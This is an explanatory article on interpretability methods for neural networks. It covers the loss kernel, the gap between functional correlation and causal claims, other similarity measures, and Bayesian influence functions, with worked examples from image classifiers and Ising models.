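# Functional correlation between inputs and causal claims in neural network interpretability

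## What it means for a model to treat two inputs alike

Functional correlation is a statistical association between a trained neural network's responses to two inputs, which an experimenter measures while varying something in the network. For example, a network might have learned to name the breed in two photographs, one of a beagle and one of a wire-haired fox terrier. The experimenter changes the network's internal numbers very slightly, thousands of times, and after each change records the network's error on each photograph. If the two errors tend to rise and fall together, the photographs are functionally correlated in that network.

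Interpretability researchers use correlations between a network's errors on different inputs to find out which inputs it treats alike. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compared 10,000 photographs pair by pair, using a 2014 image classifier called Inception-v1, and drew a map that places photographs with correlated errors close together. Dogs fill one large region of the map, with primates next to them and birds after that. This grouping does not by itself show that the network has a dog-recognising part that all the dog photographs pass through. Among the limitations of their method, Adam and colleagues write that "the kernel reveals functional correlation, not causation" (the kernel is their table of covariances), and they recommend using it to generate hypotheses for more targeted experiments.

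### Weights, losses and components

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. An image classifier has millions of them. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular photograph. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the photograph.

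At the end of the series the classifier assigns a probability to each label it knows. Inception-v1 has 1,000 labels, because it learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in that many classes. The per-sample loss is the model's error on one input, as a function of its weights. For an input *z* (a photograph together with its correct label) and weights *w*, the usual choice is

ℓ(*z*; *w*) = −log *p*(correct label).

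If a network gives "beagle" a probability of 90% on the beagle photograph, its loss on that photograph is about 0.11. At 50%, the loss is about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of these losses over all the training photographs small. Changing the weights slightly after that raises the loss on some photographs and lowers it on others, leaving almost none the same. The map is built from these small changes in loss.

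A component is a part of the network that an experimenter can single out and intervene on. It may be a neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of neurons), or, in language models, an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the same Inception network neuron by neuron and describes one neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle. A mechanism is the set of components and interactions that produce a behaviour, together with what each contributes. The mechanism for detecting dog heads would include the earlier neurons that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the way later neurons combine their outputs.

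To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation switches the component off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) used activation patching on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.

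### Four claims about the two dogs

"The network treats the beagle and the terrier alike" could mean at least four things:

- The co-variation claim: the losses on the two photographs vary together under a stated disturbance of the weights.
- The training-effect claim: giving the terrier photograph more weight in training would change the model's behaviour on the beagle.
- The shared-component claim: the model's behaviour on both photographs depends causally on the same component, for instance the dog-head neuron.
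- The shared-algorithm claim: the model computes its answers to both photographs by the same steps.

Each of these claims can hold where another fails, so they don't form a sequence in which each claim implies the ones before it.

The co-variation claim describes a statistic, and it is incomplete without specifying the disturbance. When Adam and colleagues let the weights move relatively far from their trained values, a photograph's neighbours on the map tended to match it in colour, but when they kept the weights close, the neighbours tended to show related kinds of things. Both maps show real correlations in the same network.

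Co-variation can also occur without any algorithm behind it. At some settings, noise in the network's last layer makes it slightly more or less likely to answer "beagle" for any input, so the losses on all the beagle photographs rise or fall together. Adam and colleagues used this effect to recover the labels of photographs perfectly in an untrained network. Such a network has no way of recognising beagles, so two beagle photographs can't share any learned steps. A beagle and a terrier are therefore a better example than two beagles, because their different labels avoid this particular problem.

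Nor does a shared component guarantee co-variation. Suppose that disturbing one component changes both losses by the same amount *a*, and that disturbing another changes the beagle's loss by *b* and the terrier's by −*b*. If *a* and *b* are independent and vary equally, the covariance of the two losses is

Cov(*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) − Var(*b*) = 0.

Both photographs depend on both components, and the correlation is nil.

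Two inputs can also depend on the same component without being processed by the same algorithm, or the reverse, and Inception has an example of each. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than having its own car neuron as one might expect. A photograph of a car and a photograph of a beagle may therefore both depend on one of those neurons, though detecting wheels and windows has little to do with detecting snouts and fur.

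For the reverse case, the same network has two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Over three layers each pathway assembles a head from corresponding parts while inhibiting the other, and only then do they feed into neurons that respond to both. If the beagle faces left and the terrier faces right, the network goes through the same steps for the two of them, up to a reflection, on different neurons. (The separation is not total. Olah and colleagues note that there are also more direct routes from the parts of a head to the later neurons.)

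The training-effect claim is about what the weights would have been after a different training run. The network did not train on the photographs on the ImageNet map, so giving one of them "more weight" means adding it to the training data. Adding a photograph can affect the network's output on another even if the network recognizes the two in different ways. Extra terriers in the training set, for example, can make the network more likely to answer "terrier" in general, which lowers the probability of "beagle" because the probabilities must add up to one. The network can also rely on the same neuron for two photographs even though extra training on one has almost no effect on the other. For example, if it already gives the terrier's correct label a probability close to one, training on that photograph has little error to correct.

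Loss covariance nonetheless supports the training-effect claim more directly than it supports claims about components or algorithms. For an idealised Bayesian learner, when one example's weight increases slightly, the expected loss on another changes at a rate equal to the negative covariance of the two losses. No comparable identity connects a covariance to a component or an algorithm.

### Three kinds of causal question

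The usual vocabulary for sorting such claims comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals, or informally, seeing, doing and imagining.

An association question about the dogs is how high the loss on the beagle is likely to be among the disturbed networks whose loss on the terrier is above average. This concerns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that one has observed *x*, and a table of covariances is the right sort of evidence for it. An intervention question is what happens to the losses on photographs like these two if one switches off the dog-head neuron. This concerns P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that someone has set *x* instead of observing it. A counterfactual question is about a single past case,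 such as whether the network, which named this beagle correctly, would still have done so on that run if the dog-head neuron had stayed inactive.

Evidence of a lower kind does not in general answer a question of a higher kind. Sales records are enough to establish that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but as Pearl points out, they do not establish what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates the formal version, the causal hierarchy theorem: agreement between two causal models at a lower level generally does not imply agreement at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same rule to claims about the internals of language models.

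Neural networks are easier to experiment on than most subjects. An experimenter can run the same photograph through the same weights with a single activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a patient's week without the drug. This makes it possible to test a counterfactual about one run, at least when the change can be specified exactly. Counterfactuals about training are harder to test. To learn whether a network would have recognised a beagle if a certain terrier had not been in the training set, the experimenter has to train it again, and two training runs usually differ by chance even when the training set is the same.

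Loss correlation is a form of association, although measuring it involves an intervention. The experimenter disturbs the weights, which causes the losses to change. But the disturbance affects all the weights at once, and the correlation is between two of its results, neither of which causes the other. With the weights fixed, the network processes the beagle and the terrier in separate runs, and nothing in one run can affect the other. The correlation therefore has to come from the weights, but it is still unknown which weights produce it and through which components.

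### A precedent in brain science

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem decades earlier and distinguished functional from effective connectivity. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as the statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, which one can detect "without any commitment to how that connection was caused". Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts over another. Estimating it requires an explicit model of what drives what, an idea that Friston and colleagues trace to work by George Gerstein and Donald Perkel in 1969 on recordings from neurons. An example in their review shows why the difference matters. One group found that a measure of statistical dependence between two regions of the cortex rose as people lost consciousness under an anaesthetic. Another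 group compared causal models of the activity, and a model with an unmeasured source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, did better than models with the measured cortical regions alone. The parallel with the dogs is imperfect, since brain regions act on each other, unlike photographs in separate runs. If anything, the photographs are the purer case, because a hidden common source is the only explanation available for their correlation.

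### Finding a pattern and testing it

Exploratory work looks for patterns worth explaining. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand, using data that played no part in forming it. Adam and colleagues present their kernel as an exploratory tool for discovering structure in data, and leave testing mechanistic hypotheses to other tools. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, an article about biomedical studies, calls it a logical fallacy to discover and confirm a phenomenon in the same experiment, and warns that exploration at the edge of what is known produces a substantial rate of false positives. A map of 10,000 photographs contains about fifty million pairs, so striking patterns can easily arise by chance.

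Suppose someone browsing the map notices the beagle beside the terrier and guesses that the dog-head neuron is responsible. Because this pair prompted the guess, it can't also count as evidence for it. To run a confirmatory test, a researcher would name the neuron, predict how much the loss should rise, and choose new photographs of dogs and of other things, all before switching the neuron off.

Whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory is separate from whether it observes or intervenes. A researcher who ablates every neuron in a layer to find out what breaks is intervening, but the work is exploratory. Another who predicts from the map that a hundred new dog photographs will correlate with one another, and then checks, is doing confirmatory work, though it can confirm only an association.

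## How similarity between inputs is measured

Whether two losses vary together depends on how the experimenter disturbs the weights. Adam and colleagues designed their disturbance around the fact that many different settings of a neural network's weights give the same function. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model. Let *u* and *v* be the changes in those weights since training ended, and suppose the loss rises by (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* by 0.3 and lowering *v* by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged. The settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε therefore form a long strip along the line *u* = −*v*, rather than a small disc around the trained weights.

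Large networks have many directions in which the weights can change without changing the outputs. For example, a common type of neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's outputs. So the size of a single weight is partly an accident of training, and so is the gradient with respect to it (how steeply the loss rises as that weight changes).

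Statisticians call models with this redundancy singular. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the whole set of weights that do almost as well as the trained ones:

*W*_ε = {*w* : *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*) < ε}.

To compute the loss kernel, Adam and colleagues sample weights roughly from the region where the total loss over the training examples stays close to that of the trained weights. They record which inputs' losses rise or fall together across these samples.

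### The probe distribution

Two things make *W*_ε awkward to use directly. It has millions of dimensions, so nobody can integrate over it, and it includes networks that are nothing like the one under study except that they have a similar total loss. Adam and colleagues replace it with a probability distribution that has a factor for each problem:

*p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−β*L*(*w*)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²).

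The first factor makes weights less probable as their training loss rises, which replaces the sharp boundary at ε with a gradual one. A large β has the same effect as a small ε. The second factor is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and γ sets how narrow it is.

For Inception, *n*β is 20, where *n* is the number of training photographs, and γ is 4,000. Other things being equal, a setting of the weights that raises the average training loss by 0.05 is then less probable by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The Gaussian alone would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.016. An ordinary Bayesian posterior has β = 1, which would make *n*β more than a million for ImageNet, so this distribution allows much larger increases in loss than an ordinary posterior would.

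### Drawing the weights

No formula gives the covariances under this distribution, so Adam and colleagues estimate them from random draws. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with two additions. With β written in, each step is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (η/2) [ (*n*β/*m*) Σ ∇ℓ(*z*; *w*ₜ) + γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*) ] + √η ξₜ.

The sum runs over a random batch of *m* training examples, 256 of them in the Inception experiment. ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and subtracting it moves the weights towards lower loss, as in training. The factor *n*/*m* scales up the batch's sum to estimate the sum over the whole training set. The next term pulls the weights back towards *w*\*, with a force that grows with their distance from it. ξₜ is random noise, drawn anew at each step, with one number for each weight. Without it the weights would settle instead of continuing to move.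 As the step size η shrinks towards zero, the distribution of the weights over the course of the run approaches the probe distribution.

These terms have to be in balance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which uses the same sampler on networks that learn by trial and error, describes what happens when they aren't. With a weak spring, a high *n*β and small steps, the sampler goes on training the network. With a weak spring, a low *n*β and large steps, it ends up with a network about as good as one picked at random. A strong spring with a low *n*β keeps the loss so close to its starting value that noise hides the changes. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), changing only the sampler's settings changed estimates of a related quantity for the same trained model by orders of magnitude.

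The sampler may not always have a good setting. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings made the sampler move each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this left the loss term with no real influence, so the draws were Gaussian noise around the trained weights. Inception is far smaller, and their result doesn't show that the same thing happened there. But the sampler is only supposed to produce weights that are near the trained ones and low in loss, so a reader of any such map needs to know how far the training loss actually rose.

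### From losses to a map

For the ImageNet map, Adam and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They started 15 separate runs of the sampler, called chains, from the trained weights and discarded the first 100 steps of each.
2. They kept the next 500 settings of the weights from each chain, 7,500 in all.
3. At each of these settings they ran all 10,000 photographs through the network and recorded the 10,000 losses.
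4. For every pair of photographs, they computed the covariance of the two losses across the 7,500 settings.

The resulting table is the loss kernel:

*K*(*z*, *z*′) = Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*z*′; *w*)], with *w* drawn from *p*.

The whole computation took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The map shows photographs from ImageNet's validation set, but the loss that guides the sampler is computed on the training set.

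The diagonal of the table holds each photograph's variance, *K*(*z*, *z*), which measures how fragile the network's answer is for that photograph. In a separate experiment, Adam and colleagues mislabelled 1,000 training photographs at random and trained the network until it converged. The average variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled photographs and 1.112 for the others. This makes sense if the network has to memorise a wrong label, since fewer settings of the weights will preserve an arbitrary exception than a rule that applies to many photographs.

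A fragile photograph can have large covariances with many others merely because its own loss swings so widely. To remove this effect, Adam and colleagues divide by the two standard deviations, which gives the ordinary correlation coefficient:

*R*(*z*, *z*′) = *K*(*z*, *z*′) / √(*K*(*z*, *z*) *K*(*z*′, *z*′)).

Suppose that under four settings of the weights the loss on the beagle is 0.10, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.12, and the loss on the terrier is 0.30, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.30. The covariance is 0.0016, which is hard to interpret by itself. The correlation is 0.95, which means that the two losses rise and fall almost together, even though the terrier's loss varies two and a half times as much as the beagle's.

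Each pair of losses must come from the same setting of the weights. Maxwell Adam, the loss kernel paper's first author, had correlated such records in an earlier forum post, where he called the sequence of losses on one input a trace. A reader pointed out that it only makes sense to compare traces from the same run, and Adam agreed. Different runs disturb the weights independently, so a match between a beagle's trace in one and a terrier's trace in another would be a coincidence.

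Adam and colleagues draw the map by first converting each correlation into a distance, *d* = 1 − *R*. Perfectly correlated inputs are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 1, and perfectly opposed ones at 2. They then apply UMAP, a program that finds each point's nearest neighbours and arranges all the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close, which distorts other distances. Before arranging the ImageNet photographs, they delete the links between those with the same label, because noise in the last layer moves the losses on all the beagle photographs together and could otherwise account for much of the map.

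### The arithmetic test

Adam and colleagues first tried the kernel on a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) for which they had a prediction. They trained it on addition and division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. For example, 60 + 50 = 13, and 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The two tasks used separate sets of symbols, to encourage the network to handle them separately. If the network used entirely separate weights for them, the covariance between the loss on an addition and the loss on a division would be zero.

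After the network reached perfect accuracy on its training examples, the researchers ran 30 chains of 800 draws each and computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. The covariances between additions and divisions formed a narrow, roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. Covariances within each task were much larger, with a long tail of very high values. UMAP produced one cluster for addition, another for division, and a small third cluster for divisions whose first number is 0, where the answer is always 0.

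The problems in the third cluster belong to the division task and use its symbols, yet they came out apart from the rest. A network could well have a shortcut for them, but Adam and colleagues did not look inside to see, and this limits the whole experiment. They scored the kernel against the task labels, and they write that they "lack a sufficient mechanistic understanding" to say whether the network does addition and division with separate weights. If it did, they would expect near-zero covariance. The separate symbols could also have contributed to the result, since a transformer stores a different set of weights for each symbol, which separates the tasks to some extent by design. The experiment establishes that the kernel can recover a split between tasks that the experimenters built into the data, but leaves open whether it recovers a split between mechanisms.

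### The ImageNet test

Adam and colleagues had no such prediction for photographs, so they compared the kernel with WordNet instead. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's labels, is a database of English that arranges concepts in a tree. "Beagle" and "wire-haired fox terrier" are leaves on the branch for dogs, which is part of the larger branch for mammals.

For each photograph, they took the 30 others most correlated with it, leaving out those with the same label, as its neighbours. They then measured how often a photograph and its neighbour belonged to the same branch at a given depth of the tree, and divided this by how often a random pair did. They call this ratio lift. If 30% of neighbour pairs share a branch and 10% of random pairs do, the lift is 3.

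Neighbours on the map shared branches more often than expected by chance, and the effect was stronger for photographs with more specific labels. Lift over chance was highest at middle depths, because almost any two photographs share a branch near the root, which leaves little room to exceed chance, and few photographs with a different label remain near the leaves. The widest gap on the map is between animals and things, with fruit and vegetables in between. Individual neighbours often share a more visual feature, such as a fluffy texture, a circular shape, a white background or a cluttered room.

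Adam and colleagues have some evidence that the kernel does not group photographs of dogs merely because they look alike. They computed it at several points during training, and at the start it had no structure apart from a few outliers. A rough split between animals and things had appeared by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and the map was stable by step 5,298. The photographs were the same throughout, so the grouping has to come from what the network learned.

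WordNet is a weaker standard for judging *how* the network treats the photographs alike, because it records how English speakers classify things. A network could group dogs by their snouts, their fur, or the carpets and lawns in the background, and lift would be high in each case. Lift also compares the similarity measure only with chance, not with other measures, some of which take much less computation.

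### Three other measures

Researchers have compared inputs in at least three other ways. Each produces a table of pairwise similarities that UMAP could turn into a map. The maps may look much the same, but a high similarity means something different in each table.

| Measure | What is compared | What varies | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | Internal states for the two inputs | Nothing in the network; the comparison runs across its neurons | The inputs activate similar neurons |
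| Gradient similarity | How each output responds to the weights | The weights, by one tiny training step | A step that moves one output moves the other |
| Loss-curve similarity | Losses at successive points in training | The weights, along the path training took | The network improved on both inputs at the same times |
| Loss covariance | Losses under random disturbances | The weights, at random near their trained values | The same disturbances help or harm both inputs |

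**Activations.** The usual method is to record the activations of one layer's neurons for each input as vectors *a* and *a*′, then compute their cosine similarity, *a*·*a*′ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*a*′‖). *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the share of hidden neurons that are either on for both inputs or off for both, which ignores the strength of the activations. Others replace the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The cosine then measures how far two inputs use the same features.

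All of these need only one pass through the network per input, but they don't measure functional correlation in the sense used here because they don't vary anything in the network. A neuron that has no effect on the answer counts as much as one that determines it. For example, two photographs of dogs on grass could look very similar in a layer with many grass-detecting neurons, even if later layers don't use the information about grass.

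**Gradients.** Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define similarity by asking how much a training step on one input would change the output on another. Take a network with a single output *f*(*x*; *w*) for an input *x*. To raise this output by a small amount δ, the smallest sufficient change in the weights is

Δ*w* = δ ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖².

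The same change in the weights moves the output on another input *x*′ by approximately

δ × ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*′) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖².

The fraction after δ is the influence of *x* on *x*′. It is not symmetric because the two gradients can differ in length, so Charpiat and colleagues also use the cosine of the angle between them. *Grad Detect* (2026) applies the same cosine to language models layer by layer. It uses the cosine because the length of a gradient fluctuates with the length of the text and with the vocabulary.

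Gradient similarity has a close relation to activation similarity. In a network where each weight is used in only one place, Charpiat and colleagues show that the dot product of the two gradients equals

Σᵢ λᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*) *a*ᵢ(*x*′),

where *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th activation and λᵢ measures how much the neurons that receive it affect the output on both inputs. This is the activation comparison with the grass problem largely repaired, since an activation that has no effect on the output gets a weight of zero. (In a network like Inception, which applies the same weights at every position in a photograph, the formula adds up the positions first.)

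Gradient similarity is also close to the loss kernel. If an experimenter adds independent noise of very small variance σ² to every weight, the covariance of the losses on *z* and *z*′ is approximately σ² ∇ℓ(*z*)·∇ℓ(*z*′), which is gradient similarity computed on losses instead of outputs. Unlike this noise, the loss kernel's probe distribution moves the weights less in directions that would raise the training loss. It also moves them far enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, and a gradient at a single point doesn't capture curvature.

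Charpiat and colleagues deliberately leave the loss out of their similarity measure. Their example was a network trained on badly aligned data to align maps with satellite images. At the end of such training, the gradient of the loss points in more or less random directions, because the remaining error is mostly label noise. A similarity based on the loss then partly reflects the labels. The same objection applies to the loss kernel. For a photograph of a beagle labelled "terrier", the kernel describes how the network's probability for "terrier" varies, regardless of what the network recognised in the picture.

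**Loss curves.** A gradient describes the network at one point in training. *Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) discusses a "path kernel" that sums the dot products of two inputs' gradients over all of training. A more direct way to use the training history is to save the network at regular intervals, record each saved network's loss on each input, and look for inputs whose loss curves have the same shape.

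Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, studied a three-layer transformer as it learned to add three-digit numbers. They recorded its loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps and grouped the loss curves with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and sets outliers aside. The clusters largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but they did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1 from the column to the right, a skill the network also needed. Even in the cluster with the highest proportion of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

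Kangaslahti and colleagues nonetheless detected carrying once they split each change in loss into parts, one for each of many directions in which training moves the weights. Each part is approximately the distance the weights move in that direction during a training step, multiplied by the slope of the loss on a given digit in that direction. They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply and clustered the resulting loss curves separately for each one. The best cluster consisted of 97% carries. This method yields many more clusters, so a high maximum is easier to reach by luck, but one of the first two directions they examined already had a cluster with 90% carries.

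An ordinary loss curve hides the skill because it adds up everything the network is learning about a digit. Loss curves can also make unrelated skills look related. If the network happens to learn two such skills at the same time, inputs that need one will have curves much like those of inputs that need the other. Random disturbances avoid this coincidence because they don't follow the training schedule. But the loss kernel also uses the total loss on each input, so it too can hide a shared skill. For example, two additions that both involve a carry might have a low correlation because most of the variation in their losses comes from something else.

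Splitting the measurement by component is one way to reduce this. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of distribution around the trained weights of language models. For each piece of text, it computes a separate number, called a susceptibility, for each component of the network, so two pieces of text can be alike with respect to one attention head and different for another.

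## What loss covariance predicts about changing the training data

An idealised Bayesian learner ends training with a probability distribution over weights rather than a single setting. For such a learner, the covariance between two losses also predicts the effect that changing the training data would have. Physicists call this kind of result a fluctuation-dissipation theorem because it relates the random fluctuations of an undisturbed system to its response to a disturbance.

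### Deriving the prediction

Give every training example *z*ⱼ an importance ρⱼ, which is normally 1. An importance of 2 has the same effect as including the example twice, and an importance of 0 has the same effect as leaving it out. The learner's distribution over weights is

*p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−β Σⱼ ρⱼ ℓ(*z*ⱼ; *w*)) × π(*w*),

where π(*w*) is a factor that does not depend on the data. If π(*w*) is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and every importance is 1, this is the loss kernel's probe distribution.

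Let φ(*w*) be anything one can compute from the weights, such as the loss on the beagle. Its expected value is a ratio of two integrals, E[φ] = *N*/*Z*, with

*N* = ∫ φ(*w*) exp(−β Σⱼ ρⱼ ℓ(*z*ⱼ; *w*)) π(*w*) d*w*,

and *Z* the same integral without φ. Now differentiate with respect to ρᵢ, the importance of the terrier. It appears only in the exponent, so differentiating either integral multiplies what is inside it by −βℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on the terrier. Dividing by *Z* turns the results into expected values:

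(∂*N*/∂ρᵢ)/*Z* = −β E[φℓᵢ] and (∂*Z*/∂ρᵢ)/*Z* = −β E[ℓᵢ].

The quotient rule combines them:

∂E[φ]/∂ρᵢ = −β (E[φℓᵢ] − E[φ] E[ℓᵢ]) = −β Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

If φ is the loss on the beagle, the right-hand side is −β times the beagle–terrier entry of the loss kernel. At β = 1, this is minus the covariance of the two losses.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) gives this derivation and points out that it is exact for any posterior, including those of singular models, and doesn't require a large dataset. The derivation also works for photographs outside the training set, like those on the ImageNet map, whose importance starts at 0 instead of 1.

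The minus sign appears because raising the terrier's importance makes weight settings with a high loss on the terrier less probable. If the covariance is positive, those settings also tend to have a high loss on the beagle, so the beagle's expected loss falls. If the covariance is negative, the beagle's expected loss rises. When φ is the terrier's own loss, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. A slight increase in an example's importance therefore never raises its own expected loss, and lowers it most when this variance is largest.

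The predicted effects are small. In the earlier example with four settings of the weights, the covariance was 0.0016. At β = 1, raising the terrier's importance from 1 to 1.1 would lower the expected loss on the beagle by about 0.00016. For Inception, β was below 0.00002, so with the same covariance the loss would change by a few billionths at most. We would expect a small effect, because the terrier is one photograph among more than a million.

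A map of correlations preserves the sign of these predictions but not their size. Two photographs whose losses barely vary can have a correlation of 0.95 and almost no predicted effect on each other.

### A magnet with a wall

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the identity with the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet as a grid of sites, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts the alignment. Elliott and Murfet took a 20 by 20 grid and disabled the column down the middle, leaving a wall with a one-site gap. They chose one spin in the left half as a probe.

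If a weak magnetic field is applied to the probe alone, the same derivation shows that the average total spin *M* of either half changes with field strength at the rate β Cov(*M*, probe spin), where β is now the inverse temperature. The sign is positive because the field makes upward spins more probable, whereas importance makes high losses less probable. One can therefore predict the response to the field from the grid's fluctuations without it.

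Elliott and Murfet estimated the covariances from 20,000 random configurations at each temperature. At β ≈ 0.35, the probe's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. This difference shows which side of the wall the probe is on, but it depends on the temperature. Below β ≈ 0.2, the spins are nearly independent and both covariances are small. Near β = 0.44, the critical point at which order spreads over the whole grid, correlations extend through the gap and the ratio drops towards 1, even though the wall is still there.

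In a second grid, regions B and C were both open to region A but separated from each other by a solid wall. At β = 0.44, each probe had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region. Probes in B and C had covariances of about 11 to 16 with A, and of 0 to 1 with the region across the wall. A reader could work out the layout from the table of covariances alone.

The β of the loss kernel plays the same role as the inverse temperature here. An experimenter who samples at the wrong β could miss a real division between two groups of inputs, or mistake a faint one for a sharp one.

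### Classical and Bayesian influence functions

Statisticians have had a formula for the effect of one training example since the 1970s. The classical influence function assumes that training ends at a single best setting of the weights, *w*\*, where the gradient of the total loss is zero:

Σⱼ ρⱼ ∇ℓ(*z*ⱼ; *w*\*) = 0.

If ρᵢ rises slightly, *w*\* has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating the equation gives *H* (d*w*\*/dρᵢ) + ∇ℓᵢ = 0. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Solving for the movement of the weights and applying the chain rule gives

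influence of *z*ᵢ on φ = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

This is gradient similarity with a correction for curvature. A gradient of a given size moves the parameters that minimize the loss less in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

The formula has no finite answer in a flat direction. For example, in the two-weight model with loss (*u* + *v*)², every entry of the Hessian is 2, so the two rows are identical and the matrix has no inverse. Moving the weights along the line *u* = −*v* doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't limit how far a push in that direction would move them. Large networks have many flat directions. The Hessian is also enormous, with four trillion entries for a network with two million weights.

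The usual fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of *H*, a step called damping that gives every direction at least slight positive curvature, and then to approximate the inverse. The leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. It handles only certain types of layer, and in language models it leaves out the attention computation.

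Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by using the covariance instead. Their Bayesian influence function is −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ), which they estimate with the same kind of sampler as the loss kernel. The loss kernel is this quantity with the sign reversed, extended to any pair of inputs. Kreer and colleagues also show how the old formula relates to the new one. If the distribution of weights around *w*\* is approximately Gaussian, the leading term of the Bayesian influence is

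−∇φᵀ (*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

which is the classical formula with γ, the strength of the spring in the sampler, as the damping constant. The covariance contains further terms for the curvature of the individual losses, which the classical formula ignores.

On Inception, the two approaches often agree. For a photograph of a wire-haired fox terrier, both EK-FAC and the covariance ranked other terriers among the most influential training photographs. They disagreed about whether training on oranges should lower the loss on a lemon, as the covariance predicted, or raise it, as EK-FAC predicted. Kreer and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that both could be right at different resolutions, because training on any fruit helps a network recognise fruit in general, but training on an orange also pulls it away from the answer "lemon". If they are right, even the sign of the predicted effect between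 a beagle and a terrier could depend on how far the sampler lets the weights move.

### Do the predictions hold when someone retrains the network?

Kreer and colleagues tested their predictions on ResNet-9, an image classifier with just under two million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained the network from scratch 100 times on random subsets of the training photographs and measured each retrained network's loss on 10,000 test photographs. They predicted the loss on a test photograph by adding up the influence scores of the training photographs in the subset.

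Kreer and colleagues measure success with the linear datamodelling score. For each retrained network, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on the test photographs, then average it over the networks. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. With the formula as they write it, a method can also raise its score by predicting which photographs are hard for the network regardless of the subset it was trained on.

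They compared the covariance with three alternatives: EK-FAC, plain gradient similarity, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection and roughly corrects for curvature. The covariance scored about the same as EK-FAC. It did slightly better on smaller sets of training photographs and slightly worse on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK, though averaging TRAK over several trained networks might have improved it. So in this network, random disturbances over a neighbourhood captured something about training that the gradient at a single point did not.

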